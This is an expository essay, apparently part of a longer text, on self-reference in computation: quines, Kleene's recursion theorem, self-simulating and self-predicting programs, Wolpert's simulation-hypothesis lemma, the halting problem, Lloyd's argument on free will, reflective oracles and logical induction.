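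Using `*` is cheating under the rules for quines, because the program gets its text from outside, as the script `cat $0` does. This rule matters if we want to know whether a program can produce its own code unaided, but a programmer who just needs the code has good reason to get it from the interpreter.

### Does the program have a model of itself?

Learning theory is the branch of computability theory that studies which functions a program can work out from examples. Case and his colleagues apply the recursion theorem widely in this field, and researchers there often describe program e in psychological terms. According to Case's course, e creates a copy of itself and runs p on the copy and the input. He treats p as the use e makes of its "self-model". In *Algorithmic Scientific Inference Within Our Computable Expected Reality* (2011), he credits such a program with "usable, perfect self-knowledge".

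This reading adds something to the theorem, because the theorem is only an equation between outputs. It does not mention a copy. Consider this one-line Python program:

```
print(24 + int(input()))
```

It is 24 characters long, a number that a programmer counted and typed into the code, so it outputs its own length plus its input, as the 80-character program above does. It satisfies the same equation, g(e, x) = length of e + x, but it never holds its own text while it runs.

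So "creates a self-model", in the sense of "models" that we gave at the start, accurately describes the program that Kleene's proof constructs, but not every program that satisfies the theorem. After the third line of E, a variable holds E's complete code, and later instructions can use it for any purpose. The phrase also separates the copy from the program's use of it, as the proof does by using the same set-up for every g. If we wanted the 24-character program to output its seventeenth symbol as well, we would have to look up that symbol ourselves.

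As with the quine, the copy is correct only because the programmer made the quotation match the rest of the code. The program does not check the copy against its code, although the word "self-knowledge" can suggest that it is able to.

The theorem does not make self-models necessary for computing anything, since, as Case says explicitly, programs can compute every computable function without self-reference. He values self-reference for short proofs and short programs, and for certain games in which one player's winning move is a program that uses its own code. He conjectures that human self-reflection may have evolved because it helped to keep brains compact and to win contests for survival. Theorems about program text cannot settle this conjecture about evolution. Case also points out that people do not perceive their own neural wiring, so human self-reflection lacks the complete copy that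 makes program e's self-knowledge perfect.

Learning theory itself uses the recursion theorem more concretely. A learner receives the values f(0), f(1), f(2) and so on of an unknown function f, and guesses a program for f after each one. It succeeds if its guesses eventually settle on one correct program. Case considers the class of computable functions that take only finitely many values and whose largest value is the code of a program for the function itself. A quine that ignores its input computes the simplest kind of function in this class, a constant function whose only value is the quine's code.

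A simple learner succeeds on the whole class by always guessing the largest value it has seen so far. But a proof using Kleene's theorem shows that no learner can succeed on the class if we forbid it to guess a program whose output contradicts a value it has already seen. A learner can therefore sometimes achieve more if it is allowed to guess hypotheses that contradict its data.

One objection is that the functions in this class are artificial, since no physicist expects a series of measurements to contain the code of the law behind it. Case asks whether natural examples exist. He hopes they do, and compares the situation with Gödel's incompleteness theorem. In 1931 Gödel used a self-referential sentence to show that arithmetic has truths that cannot be proved from its axioms, and decades later mathematicians found examples that were not self-referential. The comparison gives some reason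 to look for natural examples in learning theory, but it doesn't supply any.

Case also distinguishes low-level from higher-level self-models. A program's complete code is a low-level model, and a statement such as "I compute a strictly increasing function" is a higher-level one. His example for people is "I'm grumpy, upon arising, 85% of the time." He considers the low-level model more basic because a program with access to its code and a sufficiently powerful mathematical theory may be able to prove higher-level facts about itself.

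This ordering is reasonable for programs, though the "may" is important because some facts about what a program does are very hard to prove from its code. It is less convincing for people. Someone can learn from keeping a diary that they are grumpy in the mornings, without knowing anything about their neurons. Likewise, the 24-character program contains a correct fact about its own length without having access to its code. A system can therefore contain a high-level fact about itself without a low-level model of itself.

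## A program that prints the start of its own run

Kleene's theorem lets a program obtain its own code. The program can then use a universal program, given that code and its input, to simulate the first steps of its own run and print a record of them. Cutland proves this as theorem 1.9 in chapter 11 of *Computability*, and his joke about psychology is based on it.

### One number for many steps

A register machine outputs a single number, so one number has to represent a whole list of configurations. Cutland first encodes the registers as the product of 2 to the power of R1, 3 to the power of R2, 5 to the power of R3 and so on through the primes. He combines this product with the number of the next instruction to get one number for each configuration. He then encodes the numbers for successive configurations as one number for the whole list.

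The three-line program P counts upwards in R2 until it reaches the number in R1. On inputs 2 and 0, the starting registers are coded as 2² × 3⁰ = 4. We can combine this with the number of the next instruction using Dawar's scheme, which codes the pair x and y as 2ˣ(2y + 1). The next instruction is number 1, so the first configuration becomes 2¹ × (2 × 4 + 1) = 18. After one step, only the next instruction has changed, from 1 to 2, so the configuration becomes 2² × 9 = 36. The list 18, 36 becomes 2⁵⁵ + 2¹⁸, or 36,028,797,019,226,112.

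That number records a single step, and recording one more takes a 78-digit number. Nobody would store a trace this way on a real computer, but the proof only requires that a program can pack and unpack the numbers.

We write trace(e, x, t) for the number that codes the list of configurations of program e on input x, from the start through step t. If the program halts sooner, the list ends with its last configuration. The bounded universal program can compute this number and always halts, so trace(e, x, t) has a value for every e, x and t, even if program e runs forever on x.

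### The theorem and its proof

*For every total computable function b, there is a program that halts on every input x and outputs the trace of the first b(x) steps of its own run on x.*

The bound is the function b, which can be a constant, such as a million, or depend on the input. If b(x) = x² + 10, the program prints the first 19 steps of its run on input 3 and the first 1,000,010 steps of its run on input 1,000.

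To prove the theorem, we apply Kleene's form of the recursion theorem to g(e, x) = trace(e, x, b(x)). This g is computable because b and trace are. By Kleene's theorem, some program e outputs g(e, x) on every input x. This output is the trace of e's own first b(x) steps. Since g(e, x) has a value for every x, the program always halts.

On input x, the program that the proof constructs does the following:

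1. It assembles its own code, e, from the text between its quotation marks.
2. It computes b(x).
3. It simulates program e on input x for b(x) steps and adds each configuration to a list.
4. It outputs the number for the list and stops.

The trace begins with the steps in which the program assembles its own code, because no Turing machine starts with its own description on its tape, as the lecture notes *self reference* emphasize.

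None of the four instructions reads what the registers held earlier in the run. The program calculates the trace from its code and input, and the trace matches the run because the machine is deterministic. If a hardware fault changed a digit in a register at step 500 without affecting the later calculation, the trace would still list the digit that should have been there.

Kleene's form of the recursion theorem covers partial functions as well as total ones, so it gives us a program that simulates itself even if the simulation has no limit. The only problem is that this program never halts. Zhang and colleagues argue instead that the limit is needed because an unlimited simulation would not be a total function, so the recursion theorem would not apply.

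In Cutland's phrase "totally introspective", "totally" has the technical sense of "total" in "total function", so the program reports on every input. It need not report everything about itself. If b(x) = 3, the program reports only three steps of each run and is still totally introspective.

### The run always outlasts the report

The program cannot report its whole run, however large the bound. Suppose that the run on some input x ended within b(x) steps. The trace would then include the final configuration, in which R1 holds the output o. But o is the number for the trace, so it would code a list with an entry that contains o itself, which the definitions rule out.

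In Cutland's coding, the number for the registers in the final configuration is then at least 2ᵒ, because R1 holds o, and 2ᵒ is larger than o. Adding the next instruction and the other configurations never makes the number smaller, so the number for the whole trace is also larger than o. But that number is o, which is a contradiction. The run must therefore last longer than b(x) steps, however large a bound b we choose.

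This is the problem of Royce's map, and in this case it does make something impossible. The argument requires a coding in which the number for a list is larger than every number in the list. Any coding that spells out the contents of each register probably has this property, because it must also spell out R1.

A program can describe its whole run without writing out every step. Let g(e, x) be the number for the pair e and x. Some program then outputs its own code together with its input, and these two determine every step it takes, including the last. The pair does not contain the final configuration, which includes the pair itself, so anyone who wants that configuration has to work it out by running the code.

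Svozil (2016), in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, relies on this kind of description when he argues that a deterministic system capable of universal computation can contain a complete theory of itself. His example is a program that outputs its own code on every input. He adds that such a theory is "no entitlement to omniscience", because some of the system's behaviour remains unpredictable in general.

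An explicit trace adds no information to the code and the input, but it saves its reader the work of carrying out the steps.

### A report without a simulation

Cutland's theorem, like Kleene's, is about outputs, so it does not require the program to get its trace by simulating itself. The 24-character Python program had its own length typed into it, and a programmer can do something similar for a trace.

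A program can begin with a hundred copies of the do-nothing instruction T(1, 1). For the first hundred steps, only the number of the next instruction changes. On input x, the configurations are (1; x, 0, 0, …), (2; x, 0, 0, …) and so on up to (101; x, 0, 0, …). The program then writes out exactly this list, which is easy to compute with a formula.

The program halts on every input and outputs the trace of its own first hundred steps, so it meets the definition of a totally introspective program for the bound b(x) = 100. But it holds no copy of its code and simulates nothing. Its trace is correct because the programmer made the first hundred steps predictable enough to write down in advance.

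The program from Cutland's proof computes its trace from a copy of its own code, and the same method works for every computable bound. But as with Kleene's theorem, a correct output doesn't show that a program contains such a copy.

### Copies inside copies

The program from the proof simulates a copy of itself, which simulates another copy, and so on. The bound keeps this chain of simulations finite, as an example with numbers shows.

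Suppose the program takes 1,000 steps to assemble its code and compute the bound, which is 1,000,000 on every input. Suppose also that it takes ten real steps to simulate and record one step, which is the *overhead* of the simulation.

The program has to report its first 1,000,000 steps. It spends the first 1,000 on set-up and the other 999,000 on simulating a second copy of itself. Each simulated step takes ten steps, so the program can simulate the second copy's first 99,900 steps. The second copy also spends its first 1,000 steps on set-up, which leaves 98,900 for simulating a third copy.

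| Whose run | Steps that appear in the trace | Steps spent on set-up | Steps spent on simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Second copy | 99,900 | 1,000 | 98,900 |
| Third copy | 9,890 | 1,000 | 8,890 |
| Fourth copy | 889 | 889 | 0 |

The fourth copy never finishes its set-up, so there is no fifth. Multiplying the bound by ten adds only one more copy. The program takes 1,000 steps to set up and ten steps for each of the 1,000,000 steps it reports. The whole run therefore takes about 10,001,000 steps, and the trace covers roughly the first tenth of them.

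In 99.9 per cent of the trace, the program is simulating itself. The trace can be made more interesting if the program does some other work first. Suppose it spends 500,000 steps looking for factors of x between the set-up and the simulation. The trace then contains the set-up, the whole search, and 499,000 steps of simulation. But the program has to do the search twice, once directly and once in the simulation, where it takes ten times as many steps, and the whole run takes about 10,501,000 steps.

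If the bound is smaller than the number of steps in the set-up, the program prints only part of its set-up. With a bound of 500, for example, the trace ends before the program has finished assembling its code. Jones measured a set-up of 20,000 to 40,000 steps in Moss's language 1#, so a trace of 10,000 steps there would show only a program copying symbols. Such a trace is correct, and the program is totally introspective, but a reader would learn little from the trace about what the program is for.

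### Self-simulation without a bound

If we drop the bound, a program that tries to simulate its own run to the end and then halt will never halt. Suppose it halted after T steps. It would have simulated all T steps, using at least one real step for each, and spent at least one more step obtaining its code. That makes at least T + 1 steps, which contradicts its halting after T.

Moss sets a version of this as an exercise in *Reflective 1#*. He extends 1# with an instruction that writes the text of the running program into register R1, much like the symbol `*` that Jones and his colleagues added to their language. The exercise's program is this instruction followed by the universal program. Moss asks the reader to show that this program never halts, assuming that the universal program always takes at least as many steps as the run it simulates.

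The counting argument needs this assumption. Using Kleene's theorem, we could build a program that is universal except that it outputs 1 and stops at once when its input is the text of the program in the exercise. The program in the exercise would then halt with output 1, so that answer would be right. But the universal program would have produced it without going through the steps of the run, so the argument wouldn't apply. Whether a program can generally compute how its run will end is a different question from whether it can simulate the run.

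A program could also run forever, printing each configuration as soon as it has simulated it. This requires a machine that can print during its run, since a register machine outputs a number only when it halts. With the same set-up and overhead as before, the program prints the configuration for step n after 1,000 + 10n real steps. After 1,000,000 real steps it has printed up to step 99,900 and is 900,100 steps behind. After 10,000,000 it is 9,000,100 steps behind.

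This program falls further and further behind, but it eventually reports every step. Bertrand Russell argued something similar about the narrator of the novel *Tristram Shandy*, who takes two years to write about the first two days of his life. If the narrator lived forever, he would eventually write about every day. Pairing step n with step 1,000 + 10n matches all the steps of an endless run with only some of them, which is what Dedekind's definition of infinity requires.

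The nested copies also appear gradually. The program starts to simulate its first copy after 1,000 steps. That copy finishes its own set-up and starts to simulate another after the real machine has taken 11,000 steps, and further copies follow at 111,000 and 1,111,000 steps. If the program runs forever, there is no last copy, just as there is no last map in Royce's map. But Royce's map would have to contain all its smaller maps at once, while the program has only a finite number of copies at any moment.

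### A computer that simulates its own universe

The simulation hypothesis is that our universe is a computation on somebody's computer. David Wolpert, a researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, asks whether that computer could be one of ours. In *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis* (2024), he uses Kleene's theorem to argue that this is logically possible. The journal version is *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (2025).

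His model of a universe has two parts. One part is a computer whose memory can grow without limit. The other is the computer's environment, meaning everything else, which can be in only finitely many states. Time passes in steps, and the state of the universe at the start determines its state at every later step. Wolpert makes two assumptions about such a universe:

- *The physical Church–Turing thesis:* some program can calculate the state of the universe after any number of steps from its state at the start.
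- *The reverse thesis:* the computer inside the universe can carry out any program. For the result below, Wolpert needs a strict version, in which the computer starts with the program and then reads its input from the environment.

These assumptions seem to conflict, because together they imply that the computer, which is only a part of the universe, can calculate what the whole universe does, including itself. It would apparently have to be more powerful than it is. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) raises a similar problem. Even if the simulation leaves out the computer that runs it, the simulated beings may build computers and simulate a universe of their own, which leads to a hierarchy of simulations.

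Wolpert's self-simulation lemma shows that the assumptions are compatible. The lemma is that for any moment, say a million steps after the start, there is a program n such that a computer started with n will eventually halt with the complete state of the universe at that moment in its memory, including the computer's own state then. This holds for every initial state w of the environment.

The proof is nearly the same as Cutland's. Let g(n, w) be the state of the universe at the chosen moment if the computer starts with program n and the environment starts in state w. By the physical Church–Turing thesis, g is computable. By Kleene's theorem, there is a program n that outputs g(n, w) on every input w. By the reverse thesis, the computer can run n.

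So n corresponds to the code e, the environment to the input x, and the chosen moment to the bound b(x). Wolpert's computer outputs one state of the universe and Cutland's program outputs a list of configurations, but Wolpert notes that his results also hold for a finite list of states. A different moment will usually require a different program, which an algorithm can find.

The computer always finishes after the moment it simulates. If it had finished by then, its memory at that moment would have to contain the state of the whole universe, including the memory's own contents. The environment has more than one possible state, so describing it takes at least one more symbol, and the memory would have to be longer than itself. Wolpert proves this as a lemma, and the same argument shows that a totally introspective program cannot report its final configuration.

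He illustrates the result with a laptop whose memory can grow. Its owner loads the right program, enters the state of the rest of the universe, isolates the laptop from its surroundings and starts it. The owner is part of the environment, so the simulation includes an owner who starts a laptop. The laptop runs this copy itself, whereas von Neumann's automaton builds a copy and releases it to run separately.

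Wolpert notices that a computer could satisfy the definition just by waiting until the chosen moment and then recording the state of its environment. To exclude this, he can require that the computer have no contact with its environment after some early step. But a milder trick still works. The computer reads the environment's initial state and then just counts until the chosen moment. Its own state at that moment is easy to describe because it has only counted. It then calculates the environment's state at that moment and adds its own state to the answer. The hundred copies of T(1, 1) work in the same way.

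In a more elaborate version, the computer never stops calculating. It computes the state of the universe at one moment, then the state at the moment it finished that computation, and so on. It is always computing a past state, and it skips most of the states in between.

The counter trick also avoids the "infinite regress of copies of you" that Wolpert says self-simulation involves. At the chosen moment, the simulated laptop is still counting and has not begun to simulate anything, so it contains no copies. A laptop that spends its time simulating would contain some, but if each copy needs some set-up before it can start the next, the number would be finite, as in the table above, unless the simulation never ends.

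In the lemma, the simulated universe is the same as the one that simulates it. The inner levels run more slowly, but their computers can carry out the same programs. This refutes an older argument against nested simulations, that each level must be computationally weaker than the one above it, until some level is too weak to simulate anything.

Wolpert also proves that no algorithm can decide, for every universe, whether that universe can simulate itself. He concludes that we could never rule out that our own universe is simulating itself accurately up to some future time and inaccurately afterwards. That conclusion goes further than the theorem, which only excludes a single method that works for all universes. Someone might still settle the question for a particular universe, just as we showed that P never stops on inputs 0 and 1.

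### What the lemma implies about us

Wolpert concludes that if we ran such a simulation, there would be two identical instances of us, and it would be meaningless to ask which of them is "really us". The lemma supports part of this, since the simulated owner goes through the same states as the real one up to the chosen moment.

The rest depends on Wolpert's framework, which he says makes no distinction between real and simulated universes, so nothing within it can count as a difference between the two owners. Someone who believes that a simulated person lacks something a real person has, such as experience, will reject the framework at this point, and the lemma gives them no reason to accept it.

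He also suggests that if we loosely define conscious experience as thinking about one's own thinking, a modified lemma could show that it is formally possible. He doesn't work out the modification. Even if he did, the result would only be as convincing as the definition, which a program that simulates itself for a million steps already comes close to meeting.

Wolpert considers only what is logically possible and is careful not to claim that his assumptions hold in our universe. The Mapping Ignorance headline *Nothing prevents our universe from simulating the universe which is simulating it* (2026) is therefore too strong, because the laws of physics might well prevent such a simulation.

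Physicists disagree about the first assumption. *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025) argues that physical reality contains truths no algorithm can capture, and concludes that our universe is definitely not a simulation. If this were right, the physical Church–Turing thesis would fail and the lemma would not apply to us.

*Provability vs. Execution* (2025) replies that undecidable statements limit what we can prove about the universe, not what the universe or a computer can do. To show that no computer can simulate the universe, we would have to show that nature solves an undecidable problem to get from one state to the next, and there is no evidence that it does. The reply is convincing, because a universal program can carry out the steps of any register machine program, even though no algorithm decides for every such program whether it will halt.

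The second assumption looks harder to satisfy. The lemma requires a memory that can grow without limit, and it puts no limit on energy or time. Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, examines the link between information and energy and concludes that it is "(nearly) impossible" that we live in a simulation. This makes it less likely that the lemma applies to our universe, but it doesn't contradict the lemma, which covers universes with any laws.

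In our universe, the extra memory would also have to be made of matter from the environment, which Wolpert treats as a separate part with a fixed set of states. But he allows "universe" to mean only a region, or a simplified description of one, so the matter could come from outside the region. The computer would then simulate the region that contains it but not the whole cosmos.

The laptop also has to read the state of its environment before it can start. Svozil points out that a measuring device has to interact with what it measures, and so disturbs it. In classical physics we could in principle make the disturbance as small as we like, but in quantum mechanics the device and the object have to exchange at least one quantum, the smallest possible amount. Wolpert's model is deterministic and leaves out quantum effects, but he raises a related difficulty, the no-cloning theorem, which states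 that no process can perfectly copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state. He leaves open whether this rules out self-simulation at the quantum level in our universe.

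## A program that tries to predict its own outcome

A program that simulates its own run to the end never halts, but predicting a run does not always require simulating it. A one-line argument showed that P never stops on inputs 0 and 1. Perhaps a program could find a similar argument about itself and use it to predict its outcome before the run ends.

The halting problem is to find a method that, given any program and input, always answers correctly whether the program halts on that input. Turing proved that no program can do this. A short proof uses Kleene's recursion theorem, which shows that a program can compute with its own code.

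### Doing the opposite

Let D be any program that takes a code and an input and always answers "halts" or "never halts". We can then build this program, which we can call the contrarian:

```
read x
e := own code
if D(e, x) = 'halts' then loop forever
otherwise stop
```

The second line stands for the instructions that assemble the program's code. The contrarian loops forever if D answers "halts" and stops if D answers "never halts", so D is wrong about it on every input.

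Fenner's *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation* (2024) gives this proof for a closely related question, whether a program accepts its input. The proof assumes only that D, the proposed method, always answers, so every such method fails on some program. An algorithm can carry out Kleene's construction, so we can write down the program that a given method fails on.

Suppose, for example, that D simulates a program for a million steps and answers "never halts" if the program is still running. The contrarian built from this D assembles its own code and then runs D on it. D's simulation takes at least a million steps, so the contrarian is still running at its own millionth step. D therefore answers "never halts", and the contrarian then halts. Raising D's limit to a billion steps produces a new contrarian that runs for more than a billion steps.

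D can avoid false answers if it is allowed to give no answer for some programs. It could simulate the program for as long as it runs and answer "halts" if it stops. This D is right whenever it answers, and it eventually answers "halts" for every program that halts. But D simulates its contrarian forever, so the contrarian never halts and D never answers.

Fenner sets an exercise about a program that runs itself on the same input and reverses the result, without using D. Like other programs that simulate their own run to the end, it never halts. It therefore never gets a result to reverse, so there is no paradox.

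### Rice's theorem

We might hope to avoid the problem by asking about something other than halting, such as whether a program ever outputs 0. Rice's theorem, named after the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice, shows that this doesn't help:

*Take any property that some computable partial functions have and others lack. No program correctly decides, for every program, whether the function it computes has the property.*

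Vassos Hadzilacos's *Recursion Theorem* (2025), a set of lecture notes from the University of Toronto, proves that no program can decide whether any given program's behaviour has a particular property, if some programs have that property and others lack it. Suppose that D decides whether a program outputs 5 on input 0. We write a program that obtains its own code and runs D on it. If D returns yes, the program outputs 6 on every input, and if D returns no, it outputs 5 on every input, so D is wrong in both cases. For any other such property, we replace the two outputs with the behaviour of a program that lacks the property and one that has it, respectively.

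So a program has no general method for determining whether it computes a total function, or whether it computes the same function as some other program. However, the theorem covers only properties of the function. We can check whether a program contains a jump instruction by reading its text. The bounded universal program can check whether a program stops within a thousand steps on input 0, because that depends only on a finite part of the run. Neither is a property of the function, since two programs can compute the same function and differ in both respects. A program can therefore still obtain its own code and the start of its own run.

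Some properties that Rice's theorem doesn't cover are also undecidable. Call a program minimal if no shorter program does the same thing. Fenner and Hadzilacos both prove that no program can list infinitely many programs that are all minimal. If one could, another program could obtain its own code, search the list for a program longer than itself, and then behave exactly as that one does. The listed program would then have a shorter equivalent, so it wouldn't be minimal.

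Extra information about the program may not help either. Suppose we know that a program outputs 1 on only finitely many inputs and 0 on all others. Fenner shows that no program can compute, for every such program, an upper bound on how many inputs get a 1. If one could, another program could compute the bound n for its own code and then output 1 only on inputs 0 to n. It would output 1 on n + 1 inputs, exceeding the bound.

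### Programs that are right about themselves

None of these theorems implies that a program is always wrong about itself. Here is a program for the register machine:

```
1.  S(1)
2.  S(1)
3.  S(1)
```

On input 0, the program outputs 3 and stops after exactly 3 steps, so its output is the number of steps in its whole run, including the last one. A program cannot output the complete trace of its own run, because the trace would have to contain the output. A step count does not have this problem because it is only a number.

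We could call this a coincidence, since on input 5 the program outputs 8 and still takes three steps. But being right in one case is always easy. For any single program and input, one of these two programs gives the correct answer to the halting problem:

```
print('halts')
print('never halts')
```

We may not know which one it is. What Turing ruled out is a single program that gives the correct answer in every case.

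The contrarian makes D wrong because of what it does with D's answer. Other programs can obtain their own code, run D on it and do something else with the result:

| After running D on itself, the program | If D answers "halts" | If D answers "never halts" |
|---|---|---|
| does the opposite | it runs forever, and D is wrong | it stops, and D is wrong |
| does what D predicts | it stops, and D is right | it runs forever, and D is right |
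| stops in any case | D is right | D is wrong |

Unlike the contrarian, which cannot correctly predict its own outcome, the program in the second row always does. It halts if D answers that it will and runs forever if D answers that it won't, so either answer is correct.

### Predictions with a deadline

The halting problem sets no limit on how long a program can run, but most decisions have a deadline. If every program must stop by a known time, we can find out what any program does by simulating it until then. The remaining question is whether we can predict the outcome any sooner.

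Let Q be a program that tries to predict whether other programs will output 0 or 1. We choose a number s and build this program, C:

```
read x
e := own code
run Q(e, x) for at most s steps
if Q has answered 0 then output 1
otherwise output 0
```

C always halts. If Q answers 0 within s steps, C outputs 1, and if Q answers 1 within s steps, C outputs 0. So any answer Q gives within s steps is wrong, and if Q predicts C correctly, it takes more than s steps. This holds for every s, though C depends on s.

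Because the simulation has overhead, correctly predicting C could take fewer steps than running it. With the earlier set-up of 1,000 steps and an overhead of ten, C may need about 10,001,000 steps if s is 1,000,000. The argument shows only that a correct Q needs more than 1,000,000. Q might answer correctly after 2,000,000 steps, when C still has most of its run left. That answer would not affect C, which stops its copy of Q at 1,000,000 steps. With an overhead of two instead of ten, Q would need more than about half of C's running time.

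C also defeats only the predictor we built it from. A different predictor could contain a line that recognises C's code and immediately gives the right answer, but it would fail on a program built from it in the same way. Every program therefore has some predictor that is fast and correct for it, although no single predictor is fast and correct for all programs.

Suppose C's output is its decision, and C uses Q to predict that decision in advance. If Q returns a forecast while C can still use it, the forecast is wrong, because C's instructions reverse it. Q can return a correct forecast only after C has stopped waiting for one. C therefore cannot get a correct forecast from Q in time to take it into account when deciding.

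This limit depends on how C responds to forecasts. If a program counts to a million and then outputs 0 whatever its input, anyone who reads its code can predict the output long before the count is over. Such a program could contain a forecast of its own decision from the start.

### Lloyd on decisions

In *A Turing test for free will* (2013), the physicist Seth Lloyd applies these theorems to people to explain why we feel that we have free will, even if the laws of physics determine every decision. He doesn't try to settle whether we do have it. He assumes that these laws govern the decider, which may be a person, a dog or a phone, and that a computer could in principle simulate them. We can then treat the decider as a program that receives a description of a problem and outputs yes, outputs no or never answers.

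The halting theorem implies that no general method can determine whether a decider will reach a decision, let alone which one. Lloyd adds that this remains true even if we tolerate some mistakes. Better methods can fail less often, but each must still fail sometimes.

Real deciders have limited time, so he also considers deciders with a time limit T and counts a failure to answer in time as a no. His proof adapts an argument that Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. Suppose some program could work out every decider's answer within the limit. We could then build a decider that takes any decider's description, works out how that decider answers when given its own description, and gives the opposite answer. When given its own description, this new decider would have to give the opposite of its own answer, which is impossible. A general method of prediction must therefore sometimes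 take longer than T. Hartmanis and Stearns showed that time of the order of T² is enough to compute the reversed answers.

Lloyd drops the important qualifier "sometimes" in the last point of his summary, where he writes that a time-limited decider takes longer to simulate her decision-making than to carry it out. This is reasonable for a simulation that goes through every step, but a prediction can use shortcuts, as it does for the program that counts to a million. He also says that anyone who wants to predict our decisions must on average put in at least as much computation as we do, but the proof does not cover averages.

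Lloyd himself describes a shortcut. For years he and his wife had lunch at Josie's, a restaurant in Santa Fe. He would study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, but his wife always knew that he would order the half plate of chile rellenos.

The "Turing test" of his title has four questions, which a decider puts to itself:

- Am I a decider?
- Do I decide by a process that a computer could simulate?
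- Can I simulate my own behaviour and that of others, at least in part?
- Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?

A thermostat fails Lloyd's test for free will because it has only two internal states and cannot simulate anything. A phone's operating system could pass. The last of the test's four questions is whether the decider can predict its own decisions beforehand. According to Lloyd, a decider that answers yes to the first three questions and no to the last is likely to believe that it has free will, and one that answers yes to all four is lying. That accusation is fair only if the last question means *all* decisions, because a person can truthfully predict some of them, such as what to eat for lunch.

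His argument explains why a decider that can respond to forecasts may have to think a decision through to learn the result. The theorems don't establish whether this accounts for the human feeling of freedom, which is a psychological question.

### Three older limits on knowing oneself

Lloyd presents his proof as a precise version of two earlier suggestions. Karl Popper suggested in 1950 that paradoxes like Gödel's can prevent a system from predicting its own future behaviour. Donald MacKay argued in 1960 that a free choice has a logical indeterminacy. This does not require any chance in nature, because it concerns only what someone can consistently predict.

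A program that reads a prediction and reverses it shows how this can happen:

```
read p
output 1 - p
```

This program outputs 1 if we give it the prediction 0, and 0 if we give it the prediction 1, so any prediction we give it is wrong. This argument assumes only that the program receives the prediction and acts against it. It needs neither the recursion theorem nor any assumption about speed. We can still predict the output correctly if we hide our prediction from the program, for example by giving it a 0 and writing "1" on a hidden piece of paper. Lloyd likewise accepts that a neuroscientist might correctly predict a person's decision before the person knows it.

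Self-measurement raises a similar difficulty. Svozil assumes that measuring a property always changes it, turning each possible result into a different one. If a system could list every measurement it can make on itself, we could define a new measurement that differs from each listed one at some point, much as the contrarian differs from whatever D predicts. No measurement on the list would then produce the new one's results.

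The proof assumes that *every* result changes, so one exception is enough to block it. For example, a thermometer usually warms or cools the water it measures, but if it is already at the water's temperature, it changes nothing and its reading is correct.

Thomas Breuer argued in 1995 that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. For a system with finitely many states, this follows from counting. Suppose a measuring device has eight possible states and the rest of the system has two. The whole system then has sixteen states, too many for the device to distinguish with eight readings. This holds even if the measurement disturbs nothing and the device never acts on the result. A totally introspective program does not break this limit, because it reports configurations from earlier in its run, not its present one.

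Breuer's limit follows from the observer being only part of the whole. The other arguments in this section rely on swapping 0 and 1, which changes every prediction if only 0 and 1 are allowed. If a prediction can also be a probability, the swap leaves ½ unchanged, because reversing the output of a program that outputs 1 with probability p changes p to 1 − p.

### An oracle that may answer at random

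*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses this loophole to let programs predict each other. It begins with Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that have each other's code and predict each other perfectly. Whatever they choose, the loser should have chosen differently, so perfect prediction is impossible. If the players simulate each other, neither simulation ever finishes.

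In computability theory, an *oracle* is a source of answers that a machine can consult during its run, including answers that no program could produce. A halting oracle, for instance, correctly answers whether a given ordinary program halts. But it does not solve the problem of the two players, because it cannot in general predict machines that consult the halting oracle themselves.

A reflective oracle answers questions about machines that consult the same oracle. Each question names a machine M and a probability p, and asks whether M outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. For machines that are certain to halt with output 0 or 1, the oracle follows these rules:

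- If the probability is greater than p, the oracle always answers yes.
- If it is less than p, the oracle always answers no.
- If it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

Now let K be a contrarian machine that asks the oracle whether K outputs 1 with a probability greater than ½. K outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. We can try out each possibility:

| Suppose K outputs 1 with probability | The oracle then answers | So K outputs 1 with probability |
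|---|---|---|
| more than ½ | always yes | 0 |
| less than ½ | always no | 1 |
| exactly ½ | yes half the time, no half the time | ½ |

The first two rows are contradictory, but the last one is consistent. In that row, the oracle answers at random and K reverses the answer, so K outputs 1 half of the time.

The same reasoning works for other probabilities. If K queries the oracle about 0.8 instead of ½, the only consistent solution is for the oracle to return yes in 20 per cent of cases and K to output 1 in the other 80 per cent.

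A machine can use the oracle to find its own probability of outputting 1 as accurately as it likes. For the original K, the oracle always answers yes when asked whether this probability is above 0.49, and no when asked whether it is above 0.51. The oracle makes self-prediction consistent by supplying only probabilities, so K cannot learn which output the current run will produce. The oracle's answers are independent, even when the question is repeated, so one answer doesn't reveal the next.

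Fallenstein and colleagues also use the oracle to make decisions. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, action 0 is worth 0.20 to an agent and action 1 is worth 0.15. We build an auxiliary machine that outputs 1 with probability (0.15 − 0.20 + 1)/2 = 0.475. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than ½. The answer is no, so the agent takes action 0, the better one. In general, the values of the actions may depend on what other agents do, and those agents can consult the same oracle.

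When several such agents play a game, they always reach a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. In Matching Pennies, each player chooses heads half the time, and the randomness comes from the oracle.

Reflective oracles are not computable. Fallenstein and colleagues prove with a fixed-point theorem that a reflective oracle exists, but their proof does not provide a program that acts as one. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) reports that some reflective oracles are limit-computable and others are not. If an oracle is limit-computable, a program can approach its correct values by repeatedly revising its estimates, but in general no program can tell when an estimate is good enough. The paper also points out that all players must share one reflective oracle and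 that this assumption is hard to justify.

### Probabilities that improve with time

We can avoid oracles if we accept predictions that are only approximately correct, and only eventually. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an ordinary algorithm that assigns a probability to every sentence in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. The algorithm revises these probabilities in stages, called days, while a slow process proves one theorem after another.

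"Logical Induction" defines good probabilities by comparison with a stock market whose traders are programs. The probability of a sentence is the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A *logical inductor* is a sequence of prices against which no efficiently computable trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The paper's algorithm combines more and more traders into one and searches each day for prices at which this combined trader can gain almost nothing.

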